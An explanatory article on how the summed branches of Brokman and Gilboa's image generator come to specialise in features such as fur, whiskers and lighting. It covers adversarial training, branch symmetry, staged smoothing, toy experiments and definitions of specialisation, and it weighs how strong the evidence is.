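# How branches of an image-generating network come to specialise in fur, whiskers, lighting and other parts

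## What a branched image generator is

A branched image generator is a neural network that makes a picture by running several smaller networks, called branches, side by side and adding up their outputs pixel by pixel. The branches have the same design and train together on the same task, and nobody assigns them parts of the picture. Brokman and Gilboa (2022) reported in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* that the branches nevertheless specialised in features that people can name, such as fur and whiskers in animals or lighting in faces. The finding comes from a preprint whose evidence on generated images consists largely of pictures, so it remains unclear how widely this specialisation occurs and why.

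### How a generator learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights, which is called random initialisation. A loss function then gives a single number for how badly the network does on some examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

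For a network that labels photographs the loss is easy to write down, because each photograph has a correct label. A network that invents faces has no correct face to match. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, got round this by training two networks against each other. The generator outputs images. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the real training data. With $G$ for the generator, $D$ for the discriminator, $x$ for a real image and $z$ for the random numbers from which the generator starts, the two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

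$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the total and the generator's weights to lower it. In the 2014 experiments, the two networks took turns, one step each. The inventors of this method, called adversarial training, compared it to counterfeiters and police who improve by competing. In theory, with unlimited capacity, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. In practice, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the balance between the networks as extremely delicate and the training as notoriously unstable.

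The discriminator is differentiable, so gradient descent can work backwards through it to find whether making each pixel of a generated image slightly lighter or darker would raise the discriminator's estimate. When the adversarial loss is the only loss, the generator learns only from these pixel-by-pixel corrections, which contain no labels for whiskers or eyes.

The 2014 generator started from random numbers, but in image-to-image translation the generator starts from a picture and maps it into another visual domain, for example turning a cat into a dog. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) does this across several domains with a single system. Its generator takes a picture and a style code, a list of numbers that sets the look of the result (survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, 2025). Brokman and Gilboa adapted that generator and simplified its training.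 They dropped the loss terms that reward varied styles and the cycle loss, which ties a translated picture to its original by requiring that the translation work in reverse. Their version uses the adversarial loss and a different method of keeping the output faithful to the input, which the next part describes.

### Branches and their sum

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh et al., 2021) describes a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily lacks access to parallel information, which still reaches later layers. Its earliest example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's designers split the first two layers in half so that training could run efficiently on two graphics processors, and the halves exchanged no information until they rejoined. More layers follow, so the output of each AlexNet branch is processed further.

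Brokman and Gilboa's branches meet later, at the very end. Each one is a slimmed-down copy of the whole StarGAN v2 generator, and the only thing that happens to their outputs is addition:

$$f(x) = v_1(x) + v_2(x) + \dots + v_M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input picture, $M$ is the number of branches (nine in the image experiments) and $v_k(x)$ is the output of branch $k$. The branches have identical architectures but share no weights. Each $v_k(x)$ is the component that branch $k$ contributes, and it has the full size of the finished picture. Since no layer comes after the sum, each component can be viewed directly as an image that lines up exactly with the finished one. Finding out what an internal part does takes much more work in most networks.

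For the image experiments Brokman and Gilboa added one more term, a heavily smoothed copy of the input, which they write $R$:

$$f(x) = R + v_1(x) + \dots + v_M(x)$$

This base image replaces the cycle loss. It carries over the broad layout and colours of the input, and the branches add whatever else the discriminator's corrections require.

A strip of three grey pixels and two branches are enough to show the arithmetic. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white.

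| | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image $R$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Component $v_1$ | +0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Component $v_2$ | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Finished image | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The base image is a flat grey. The first branch lightens the left pixel and slightly darkens the right one, the second branch puts a dark mark in the middle, and the total is an ordinary picture with every value between 0 and 1. Each branch's output is a set of changes to the picture, which can be positive or negative. A blurred copy of a cat, for example, is too bright wherever the sharp cat has a dark stripe or a pupil, so a branch has to add negative numbers there to darken it. Zero means that a branch leaves the pixel alone. Brokman and Gilboa kept zero out of the target values in one of their small test problems because it would have made it harder to see when a branch contributed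 nothing.

Negative values also arise when one branch corrects another. If the first branch overshoots and puts +0.6 on the left pixel, the second can still bring the total to 0.9 by contributing −0.2. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* that in any system that compares only the blended output with the desired one, each network has to cancel the residual error left by all the others. A dark patch in a component may therefore correspond to something dark in the picture, or it may only correct another branch's excess, and you can't tell which from the component alone. To make their components visible in print, Brokman and Gilboa raised the contrast, and for faces they also added each component a second time to the finished image to exaggerate its effect.

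Many other splits give the same strip. One branch could contribute +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 while the other contributed zeros, and the finished image would not change. The discriminator receives only the bottom row of the table, so the loss is the same whether both branches contribute, only one does, or both produce huge values that cancel.

### Why no branch has a role of its own

If every branch of a trained generator receives the same input and the branches' outputs are added together, exchanging all the weights of branch 2 with all the weights of branch 7 doesn't change the picture produced from any input, because addition gives the same result in any order. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey transformations like this, which change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. Swapping neurons, or whole components along with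 their weights, is a standard example. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, count $H!$ equivalent arrangements for a layer of $H$ hidden nodes. By the same count, a generator with nine branches has 362,880 equivalent arrangements.

So the design does not assign whiskers to any particular branch. If one branch does end up drawing them, its number in a printed row of components is arbitrary, and a different branch could draw them after a second training run. According to Brokman and Gilboa, the branches have identical roles "in principle" and differ only in their random starting weights.

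The exchange argument is strictly true only for the plainer of two versions that Brokman and Gilboa trained, in which the base image is a simple Gaussian blur and every branch receives the full picture. They reported that this version produced similar components of lower quality. In the better version, an additional small network smooths the input in stages. The image left at the end becomes $R$, and each branch receives the detail from a different stage. (They call this procedure nonlinear diffusion; it is a smoothing method, unrelated to the diffusion models that generate images out of noise.) Exchanging the weights of two branches would change the output here, because each set of weights would process the other's input. The branches have no labels, but their different inputs could easily push them towards different kinds of detail.

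Random initialisation lets the branches become different from one another. If two branches receive the same input and start with exactly the same weights, they produce the same component. The corrections from the discriminator depend only on the finished picture, so they are the same for both branches, and gradient descent changes both sets of weights by the same amounts. The branches therefore stay identical however long training runs, unless some other source of randomness separates them. Nine identical branches would be equivalent to one branch with its output multiplied by nine. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, include ensembles of networks among the systems with this symmetry, and describe the symmetric states as low-capacity ones that gradient-based training cannot escape.

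The argument holds on real hardware, at least for identical features inside a classifier. *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?* (2019) describes a deep image classifier that started with identical features in each layer and still trained to about the same accuracy as a conventionally initialised network. Rounding error separated the copies, because the graphics processor adds numbers in parallel in no fixed order, which produces tiny discrepancies. When the experimenters switched the software to a deterministic mode, the copies never separated and the network did not train. In *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020), the later version of that work, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry trained a small network on handwritten digits after filling its hidden layer with copies of a few units. (This is Dar Gilboa, not the Guy Gilboa of the branch study.) The fewer distinct units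 the network started with, the worse its test accuracy, but adding a little independent noise to each copy mostly restored the accuracy.

A small initial difference is thus enough to let branches diverge, but not to make them divide the work. Suppose each of two branches multiplies an input of 1 by a single weight, and their outputs should sum to 1. If the weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.7 too low. Gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount at every step, because each affects the sum in the same way. The gap between them therefore stays at 0.1, and training ends with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the branches share the job almost evenly. For one branch to take over the job, some further mechanism has to amplify the initial difference.

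### Adding, routing and pasting

Addition is one of three common ways to combine parallel networks, and the other two have such a mechanism built in.

A router is a small extra network that looks at the input and decides which branch should handle it. Jacobs and colleagues (their word for a branch is "expert", and for the router "gating network") changed the loss to go with it. Write $d$ for the desired output, $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the router picks it. A loss on the blend is

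$$\Big\| d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\|^2$$

and they replaced it with a loss on each expert separately:

$$\sum_i p_i \,\| d - o_i \|^2$$

Under the second loss, every expert has to produce the whole answer. An expert that does better than the weighted average on an input receives more of the responsibility for that input, so its lead grows. Routed experts based on this approach are now common in large models, and they are intended to specialise.

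In pasting, each branch produces a complete image and a mask that gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. At each pixel, the weights of all the branches sum to 1, and the finished picture mixes the branches' images in those proportions. When the masks are sharp, so that one branch has weight 1 and the rest have 0, each branch fills its own region of the picture. A sharp mask can cut out an eye, but it cannot separate the shine on a cheek from the skin underneath, because both occupy the same pixels. When the branches' outputs are summed instead, components for lighting and texture can overlap across the whole face.

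A plain sum of branches has no router or masks, and the loss applies only to the total. Research on experts gives a reason to expect this to work against specialisation. Jacobs and colleagues argued that a loss on the blended output couples the networks strongly, so they cooperate and many of them take part in every case. Hinton makes the same point to students in *Mixtures of Experts*: if training always averages the predictors, each one learns to compensate for the combined error of the others, so anyone who wants specialists should compare each predictor with the target separately. Both arguments describe a tendency in systems trained on known targets, and neither proves that a summed image generator must share its work evenly. Brokman and Gilboa describe the opposite tendency. In their experiments, few branches, often only one, are active in any one aspect of a task, and some contribute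 almost nothing to any input. Why would interchangeable branches, trained only on their total, end up with different jobs that people can name?

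## The experiment on animals and faces

The evidence that summed branches take on jobs people can name comes from one generator design, which Brokman and Gilboa trained on photographs of animals and portraits of people. They reused the photographs and most of the design from StarGAN v2, which may account for some of what the branches learned.

### The photographs and their labels

Choi and colleagues assembled the animal pictures for StarGAN v2 and called the set AFHQ. It holds 15,000 close-ups of faces from the photo sites Flickr and Pixabay, 5,000 each of cats, dogs and wild animals. They discarded poor pictures by hand and aligned the rest so that the eyes are at the centre. The portraits come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, which they divided into men and women.

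If alignment puts the eyes in nearly the same place in every picture, a branch that has only learned to add detail to the middle of the frame will look like a specialist in eyes. Shifting the input picture sideways would test this, because a branch that responds to eyes would add its detail wherever the eyes moved.

The training uses no part labels, but the division into domains gives the branches some information about how cats, dogs and wild animals differ. StarGAN v2's discriminator has a separate output for each domain, which estimates whether an image is a real member of that domain. When the generator turns a cat into a dog, only the dog output counts, so the corrections favour whatever makes the picture more convincing as a dog.

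### Nine generators and one loss

The full-size StarGAN v2 generator for animals has twelve blocks of layers. The first four shrink the picture from 256 × 256 pixels to a 16 × 16 grid with 512 numbers at each position, the next four work at that size, and the last four enlarge the result back to 256 × 256. The style code rescales and shifts the numbers inside the network in the second half of the blocks. Brokman and Gilboa's nine branches are slimmer networks of this type, and their layout doesn't confine any of them to one region of the face.

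For human faces, Choi and colleagues used a deeper generator and added heatmaps from a method for locating facial landmarks. Branches that kept the heatmaps would receive hints about where the eyes and mouth are, so components that pick out parts of a human face would be less surprising than components that pick out whiskers.

StarGAN v2's training objective has four terms:

$$L_{\text{adversarial}} + a\,L_{\text{style}} - b\,L_{\text{diversity}} + c\,L_{\text{cycle}}$$

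The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much the added terms count. The style term penalises the generator when another network cannot recover the style code from the finished picture, and the diversity term rewards it for producing different pictures from different style codes. Brokman and Gilboa kept only the adversarial term because they wanted a training objective that was easier to interpret. That loss does not reward the branches for differing from one another, so any division of work must come from something else, such as the starting weights, the inputs or the course of training.

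### Why the generator needs a base image

The cycle loss had a job that the adversarial loss cannot do:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| x - G(G(x,\tilde{s}),\hat{s}) \big\|_1$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is a style code for the new domain and $\hat{s}$ is the style code of the original picture. The inner $G$ turns a cat into a dog, and the outer $G$ turns the dog back into a cat with the original cat's style. The loss adds up how much each pixel of the result differs from the original. To keep the loss low, the generator has to preserve things like the animal's pose in the dog picture, because it needs them to reconstruct the cat.

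Without this term, a generator could ignore the cat and draw any convincing dog. The adversarial loss would not penalise this, because the discriminator never compares the dog with the original cat.

The architecture makes it easy for the output to stay faithful to the input, because the base image $R$, a blurred copy of the cat, is already in the sum before any branch contributes. To draw a dog that faces the other way, the branches would first have to cancel the blurred cat by adding its negative. The loss allows this, but sharpening the blur into a dog in the same pose takes much smaller changes.

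The blurring also affects which features are left for the branches. A heavily blurred cat has no whiskers or fur texture, so the branches have to supply them for the picture to pass as real. This explains why whiskers appear somewhere among the nine components, but not why one component holds most of the whiskers and another most of the colour.

### Smoothing the picture in stages

In the version of the generator with the better-looking components, a small trainable network, $p$, smooths the photograph gradually. The process starts from the photograph $x$ and changes it at a rate that $p$ determines:

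$$u_t = -p(u), \qquad u(0) = x$$

Here $u$ is the picture as it stands at time $t$, and $u_t$ is how fast each of its pixels is changing. The network $p$ has eight layers and about 40,500 weights, and it outputs an image of the same size as its input. From this process Brokman and Gilboa extract the detail that disappears at each stage:

$$\phi(t) = t\,u_{tt}$$

where $u_{tt}$ is the rate at which $u_t$ itself changes.

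This example with one pixel shows why the formula picks out detail. Suppose a pixel on a pale hair has brightness 0.8, the surrounding fur has brightness 0.5, and smoothing lowers the pixel's brightness by 0.1 per unit of time until it matches the fur at time 3. Then $u_t$ is −0.1 before time 3 and 0 afterwards, so it jumps by 0.1 at time 3, and $u_{tt}$ is zero at all other times. Multiplying the jump by the time gives 0.3, the original difference in brightness between the hair and the fur. This full difference appears in $\phi$ at time 3, when the hair disappears from the picture.

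Adding up $\phi$ over the whole process, with integration by parts, gives

$$\int_0^T t\,u_{tt}\,dt = T\,u_t(T) - u(T) + x$$

Since $u_t(T) = -p(u(T))$, this rearranges to

$$x = \int_0^T \phi(t)\,dt + R, \qquad R = u(T) + T\,p(u(T))$$

So $R$ is the last smoothed picture plus a correction, which disappears if the smoothing has come to a standstill by time $T$. In the example, $R$ is 0.5 and the detail is 0.3, which together restore the original 0.8. A computer has to take separate steps, so the integral becomes a weighted sum. With nine branches there are ten steps, which yield nine bands of detail, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_9$. Each band goes to a different branch:

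$$f(x) = R + v_1(\phi_1) + \dots + v_9(\phi_9)$$

The hair is a simple case because it fades at a constant rate. The method resembles spectral total variation, Gilboa's earlier technique for separating textures by scale. His group, the Vision-and-Sensing Lab, offers code for it with an example that removes selected bands of texture from a picture. A learned $p$ need not behave so regularly. The formula for $x$ holds whatever $p$ computes, so it does not require $p$ to smooth its input. Brokman and Gilboa inferred that $p$ had learned to smooth because $R$ was a smoothed copy of the input.

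They also noticed that $R$ could fluctuate during training between a slightly smoothed photograph and a heavily smoothed one, and at times it was a single flat colour. The branches have little to add when $R$ is slightly smoothed but have to draw the entire animal when it is flat, so the job they divide among themselves changes as $R$ does.

In this version the branches differ in their inputs as well as their random weights, because the smoothing step was meant to give each branch an input only weakly correlated with the others. This complicates the claim that the branches specialise. If each branch learned only to pass its band through with the right weight, the sum would be the original photograph, and the nine components would still look different, perhaps with fine hairs in one and broad patches in another. Many of the published examples show regenerated photographs, and passing the bands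 through would work very well for that task. Placing each band beside the component made from it would show how much the branch had changed it. The plainer version, which gives every branch the same photograph, also produced similar components, so the separate bands cannot be the whole explanation.

### What the components looked like

In the animal pictures, Brokman and Gilboa identified components for colour patterns, fur textures, whiskers and contours, hue, and the eyes and nose. In the faces they saw specular light (the mirror-like shine on skin), diffuse light (the soft light that a matt surface scatters in all directions), hue, texture and make-up. These features are of rather different kinds:

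| Kind of feature | Animals | Human faces |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour patterns, hue | Hue |
| Fine detail | Fur textures, whiskers and contours | Texture |
| Light | | Specular light, diffuse light |
| Parts and make-up | Eyes and nose | Make-up |

An ordinary filter can separate hue from brightness, or fine detail from coarse, without using information about what the picture shows. A component that holds fur texture could therefore result from a fairly simple division by scale. Whiskers are thin, high-contrast lines, and their component also includes contours, which suggests that it captures sharp lines in general. Eyes and noses are stronger candidates for semantic specialisation, though the doubt about their fixed position still applies.

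The lighting components are the hardest to judge by eye. A bright patch on a cheek could be shine, pale skin or powder, and a single photograph isn't enough to tell which. Pictures of the same face under different lamps would test this, because a true lighting component should change with the lamps while the texture component stays much the same.

The specialisation in make-up may come partly from the domain labels. A generator that has to turn men into women does better if it changes whatever differs between the two groups of portraits, and Choi and colleagues list make-up, beards and hairstyle among the styles that vary in such a set. In *Additive Class Distinction Maps using Branched-GANs*, Kadar, Brokman and Gilboa (2023) trained a related generator to gather the differences between men and women in one branch. For women, that branch highlighted make-up on the lips and eyes. The 2022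 generator was not trained to do this, but its adversarial loss could have led to a similar result.

Brokman and Gilboa chose all these names by looking at the finished components and describing them. Some components were hard to describe with an everyday name. They called one of the cat components "comic-like-celluloid", which describes an overall look, not a part of a cat.

The way the pictures were prepared also affects what a reader can conclude from them. Raising the contrast makes a faint component visible but hides how faint it was. If one component changes pixels by at most 0.02 and another by up to 0.5, stretching both to the full range from black to white makes them look equally strong. The face pictures instead add a component to a finished face that already contains it, which doubles its contribution. A viewer then sees a complete face with, say, brighter cheeks and reads the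 change as lighting, though the same component on its own might be an unreadable pattern of patches. The exaggerated picture does show what the component does to the face, but the familiar face around it may make the component look more meaningful than it is.

### Finding the eyes of cats

Brokman and Gilboa tested the components on one practical task, outlining the eyes in pictures of cats. Because the components line up with the generated image, an outline found in one of them fits directly over the cat.

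They used the Chan-Vese algorithm, a standard method that divides a picture into an inside and an outside. In its usual form it looks for the outline that makes the following total as small as possible:

$$\int_{\text{inside}} (I - c_1)^2 + \int_{\text{outside}} (I - c_2)^2 + \mu \times \text{length of the outline}$$

$I$ is the brightness of the picture, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the average brightness inside and outside the outline, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for long, ragged outlines. The total is small when each region is nearly uniform. The algorithm starts from a rough guess and improves it step by step, so a bad guess can lead to the wrong region.

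Brokman and Gilboa used the components for both the starting guess and the picture to be divided. They first converted the colour components to single-channel images by taking the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. Components that located the eyes and nose well provided the starting guess. For the picture, they chose components that were almost constant across the eyes, because the algorithm looks for uniform regions. The result often included the nose, so to exclude it they kept only regions that occurred in pairs on the same row, as a cat's eyes do.

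The procedure shows that, in these examples, some components contain usable information about where the eyes are. A component can even be useful because it adds no detail around the eyes. But people made several of the decisions. Somebody had to pick suitable components by looking at them, and would have to pick again after another training run because the branches are numbered arbitrarily. The final rule also relies on cats having two eyes side by side. In a dataset with centred eyes, guessing the middle of the frame might also have worked, and comparing the procedure with that guess would show how much the components contribute.

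### Missing measurements and later work

Brokman and Gilboa do not report how well the generator's components match labelled parts of a face, whether separate training runs produce the same components, or whether other people would give the components the same names. Without these results, it is hard to tell whether the components divide the work in a stable way or only appear to because of which examples were selected.

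These checks were feasible. For StarGAN v2, Choi and colleagues had collected votes on whole images from 76 online workers, with ten answers to each question. In a similar survey, people could look at a component and say what it depicts. Repeated training is slower, since the full-size StarGAN v2 took about three days on a single Tesla V100 graphics card, but a handful of runs would show whether whiskers reliably get their own component.

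Gilboa's page for the 2022 paper lists it only as a preprint and doesn't link to any code. The Vision-and-Sensing Lab's code page doesn't list the branched generator either, and nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication.

The group itself went on to build two related systems. Kadar and colleagues called theirs a preliminary report. Their generator also adds up the outputs of several StarGAN v2 branches, but it has no $R$, and every branch receives the same picture. It would have been a good test of whether specialisation appears by itself, except that they added a loss to encourage it. With $\psi_i$ for the output of branch $i$, the loss is

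$$\Big\| \sum_i \psi_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i \psi_i\Big)^2 \Big\|^2$$

If two branches each contribute 0.5 to a pixel, the squares add up to 0.5 while the square of the sum is 1, so the branches are penalised. If one contributes 1 and the other 0, the penalty is zero. Another term pushed the branches that carry no class information towards equal strength, so that no single one would produce everything. These additions suggest that Kadar and colleagues did not expect the adversarial loss alone to divide the work as they wished, though they may only have wanted cleaner components.

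The first branch also has the fixed role of carrying whatever distinguishes two classes, such as pictures with and without cars. During training, each of the other branches produces one image for each class, and the system blends the two in random proportions. The blend gives a consistent result only if the two images are nearly the same, so the class difference has to move into the first branch.

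In *DXAI*, Kadar and Gilboa (2024) turned this into a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, and released their code. Kadar and Gilboa (2026) published a journal version under the same title in *The Visual Computer*. The 2024 system no longer includes the loss that penalises overlap. It relies on the 2022 finding that branches take on different characteristics, but it adds all the branches except the first into a single image, so that image does not show whether those branches specialised.

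Kadar and Gilboa checked how much the result depends on the random starting weights. They trained the system from three different sets of weights and compared the images from the first branch, whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. On the animal photographs, the standard deviation across the three runs fell from 0.332 early in training to 0.066 at the end. This agreement is encouraging for their method, but the training assigns the first branch its role. Nine branches without assigned roles might still divide fur, colour and whiskers differently in each run.

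## What counts as specialisation

Nine components can look different even if the branches have not divided the work, so "specialisation" needs a definition that a trained network can fail to meet. Researchers have not agreed on one. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) compares the related idea of modularity to beauty in art, which everyone thinks is important but nobody can define exactly.

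### Three requirements and a fourth

Suppose we list the jobs involved in drawing a cat, such as drawing whiskers and ears, and measure the contribution $a_k(x, j)$ of each branch $k$ to each job $j$ in picture $x$. A branch is selective if its contribution is large for a few jobs and close to zero for the rest. A job is unshared if only one branch makes a large contribution to it. The division of jobs is stable if the same branches make the large contributions to each job in every picture. Specialisation requires all three properties, and any two can hold without the third. The table gives the numbers of the branches that draw the whiskers and ears of two cats.

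| | Whiskers, cat A | Ears, cat A | Whiskers, cat B | Ears, cat B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective and stable, but shared | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Unshared and stable, but not selective | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Selective and unshared in each picture, but not stable | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the hardest to spot in print because it looks the same as the first row to a reader who sees only cat A.

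Brokman and Gilboa describe the first two properties, though they allow a few branches to be active on the same job. They call the aspects of a task that a branch handles its "region of specialisation", and report that each branch is inactive in most regions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) includes stability in its definition, by which a system shows functional specialisation if a function consistently recruits only one part of it.

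A division of work that stays the same across pictures may still change from one training run to another. Two generators with different starting weights could each divide the work the same way for every cat, yet divide it quite differently from each other. Both would be specialised, but neither division would tell you much about cats in general.

A division can meet all three requirements without being meaningful to people. For example, one branch could reliably draw all the slanted strokes between two and four pixels wide, which would include some whiskers, some stripes and the edge of an ear, but people have no word for that group of strokes. Semantic specialisation therefore also requires the branches' jobs to match parts or properties that people name. Brokman and Gilboa's notion of a region doesn't require this, since they allow a region to be either structural or semantic.

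### Lookalikes

Branches can differ without specialising. Suppose two branches respond to four inputs with (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The products of their responses are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero, so the responses are uncorrelated. Yet both branches respond at full strength to every input. Brokman and Gilboa list low correlation between branches among their main observations, but unspecialised branches like these would produce it as well as specialised ones. Similarly, the networks in an ensemble each perform the whole task, but when trained separately they often give different answers in individual cases, even if they are equally accurate.

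Wiring parts of a network separately does not guarantee that they will specialise either. Béna and Goodman built a network from two modules and gave each a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The modules therefore needed to exchange only one bit of information, and each could otherwise have processed only its own digit. On two of three measures, they began to specialise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between them were present.

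Brokman and Gilboa's branches have no connections before the sum, which should favour specialisation. But in the simpler version of their generator, every branch receives the same picture, which should work against it. Béna and Goodman (2025) found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that two modules specialised much less when each received both digits. Size mattered most in that case, and the modules divided the work when one of them was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

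A branch that never activates differs from its neighbours but does not specialise in anything. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) measures inactivity and specialisation separately. Its experiments use data generated from known rules, such as different weighted sums of the same two numbers, and a network with as many modules as rules. In one of the paper's illustrations, one module never activates and another covers two rules. When there are as many modules as rules, an inactive module always means that another module has to handle more than one rule. Nobody knows how many tasks are involved in drawing a cat, so an inactive branch in the image generator could mean that the network failed to divide the work or that it has a spare branch.

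Branches inside an image generator do not always divide the work by themselves, and at the extreme, one branch does everything. In *BranchGAN*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2018) experimented with generators that had several branches, each with its own random numbers as input. Adversarial training typically left one branch dominant and suppressed the others partly or completely. These branches start from random numbers instead of a photograph, so the result may not carry over to Brokman and Gilboa's design.

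Yi and colleagues then used the suppression to assign roles. Their method, later renamed BSD-GAN, splits the generator's random numbers into five groups for pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Training starts on low-resolution pictures with only the first group switched on, and each increase in resolution adds another group. Because the earlier groups already control the large structures, a new group mostly controls the finer detail that has just become visible. In portraits, the first group came to control the overall colour, the second some of the facial features, and the rest small changes around the ears, mouth and hair. The training schedule sets the scale of detail each group controls, but Yi and colleagues say that they have no direct control over semantics.

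Other designs also assign each branch the part it should draw. *SemanticStyleGAN* (Shi, Yang and colleagues) uses a separate small network for each labelled part of a portrait, such as the hair or the eyes. Each network produces features and a depth-like map, and the maps determine which part shows at each position. The discriminator receives the finished picture with a map labelling its parts, and learns from photographs paired with the same kind of map. If the hair network drew an eye, the map would label the eye as hair, and the discriminator could detect the mismatch.

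BR, Tewari and colleagues (2022), in *gCoRF*, do this for three-dimensional heads. They first train one network on the whole head and then copy its weights into every part network, so all of these start out the same. One term of the loss that separates them is

$$\sum_i \big\| S_i \odot (R_i - I) \big\|^2$$

where $I$ is the picture to match, $R_i$ is what part network $i$ draws, and $S_i$ is a mask that equals 1 where part $i$ appears and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so each network's errors count only inside its own part. Identical branches in a plain sum would never separate, but here the masks give each copy a different correction. Finding hair in the hair network is no discovery, since with the labels exchanged another network would have drawn it.

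### Two solutions with the same loss

Nothing in a plain sum assigns roles like this, and Brokman and Gilboa's first toy problem is small enough to show by hand what that leaves open. Each branch is a single unit with one weight and one bias:

$$v_k(x) = \sigma(w_k x + b_k)$$

The function $\sigma$ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, the leak. Take a leak of 0.01. The training data are four inputs, −1, 0, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the sum of the branches has to trace a V. (The zero appears twice so that each target value has two examples.)

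Two units can do this if one has a positive weight and the other a negative one, but a single unit can't, because its output either only rises or only falls as $x$ increases. The columns headed "shared" below use the (weight, bias) pairs (0.755, 0.25) and (−0.755, 0.25), and those headed "unshared" use (0.510, 0.5) and (−1.000, 0).

| Input | Shared: unit 1 | Shared: unit 2 | Sum | Unshared: unit 1 | Unshared: unit 2 | Sum |
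|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.005 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.005 | −0.005 | 1.000 | 1.010 | −0.010 | 1.000 |

Both solutions fit the data almost perfectly. For each, the squared errors add up to less than 0.0000001, and Brokman and Gilboa counted anything under 0.0001 as a success. In the first solution the units share the job at $x = 0$ equally, and in the second one unit does it alone. Every split in between also works. For example, biases of 0.4 and 0.1 go with weights of 0.608 and −0.902. The loss is essentially the same for all of these splits, so the one a trained network ends up with depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

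The other two jobs are not open in this way. With two units, one has to handle the left arm of the V and the other the right, because neither can bend both ways. Part of the specialisation in this example therefore comes from how little a single unit can do. A branch of the image generator doesn't have this constraint, because it is a deep network that could in principle draw the whole animal.

Brokman and Gilboa show both outcomes in training. In the case they describe as more common, only one unit is active in each region. In a rarer case, the units share the job at $x = 0$, and in the same run both are inactive at $x = 1$ until the second unit takes over. They don't count how often each case occurs.

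They trained the network 1,000 times from different random weights for each number of branches between 2 and 30, and counted how often training succeeded. The success rate rose steadily with the number of branches and was close to 100 per cent from ten branches on. The starting signs could explain some of this. If all the weights start with the same sign, the sum can only rise or only fall, and gradient descent has to push at least one weight through zero before the network can fit the V. When both signs are equally likely, this happens half the time with two units but only once in 512 times with ten. Training counts as a success if the total is right, so the success rate does not show how the branches divided the work.

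The second toy problem gives better evidence on that. Its inputs are −1, 0, 1 and 2, with targets 1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Two units, (0.26, 0.25) and (−1, 0), are again enough to fit it to within 0.0001. In an example with 20 branches, Brokman and Gilboa found three active ones, counting a branch as active if it responds at least a tenth as strongly as the strongest branch. The average number of active branches stayed nearly constant as they added more branches, so almost all the extra ones were inactive. Three is more than the necessary two but far fewer than 20, which supports the claim that few branches share a job, at least for units this simple.

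### A classifier with sixteen branches

Brokman and Gilboa next ran a test on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, including horses, deer and birds. Their classifier has 16 branches, each a slimmed-down ResNet18 (a common network) with 0.08 million weights. The branches have 1.3 million weights in total, compared with about 11.2 million in one ordinary ResNet18. Each branch gives every class a score. The classifier adds up the scores for each class, limits each total to between −1 and 1, and turns the totals into probabilities. Every branch receives the same photograph, which makes this a cleaner test of specialisation than the better version of the image generator, where the branches receive different bands of detail.

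After training, some branches contributed almost nothing to any class, while others contributed strongly to particular classes and weakly to the rest. Horses, deer and birds each drew on several branches and appeared to share them. Brokman and Gilboa took the two branches that contributed most, 10 and 14, and selected the 2 per cent of test photographs in each of these classes for which each branch had the highest confidence. The photographs selected for branch 10 were close-ups of heads, whether of horses, deer or large birds, while those for branch 14 showed whole bodies, especially horses with riders.

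Whether the branches share a job depends on how finely the jobs are divided. Branches 10 and 14 share a job if recognising horses counts as one, but each has its own if recognising a horse's head and recognising a whole horse count as two. Almost any shared job will look unshared if it is divided finely enough, which is a good reason to settle the list of jobs before looking at the branches. Brokman and Gilboa found the distinction between close-ups and whole bodies by looking at the selected pictures.

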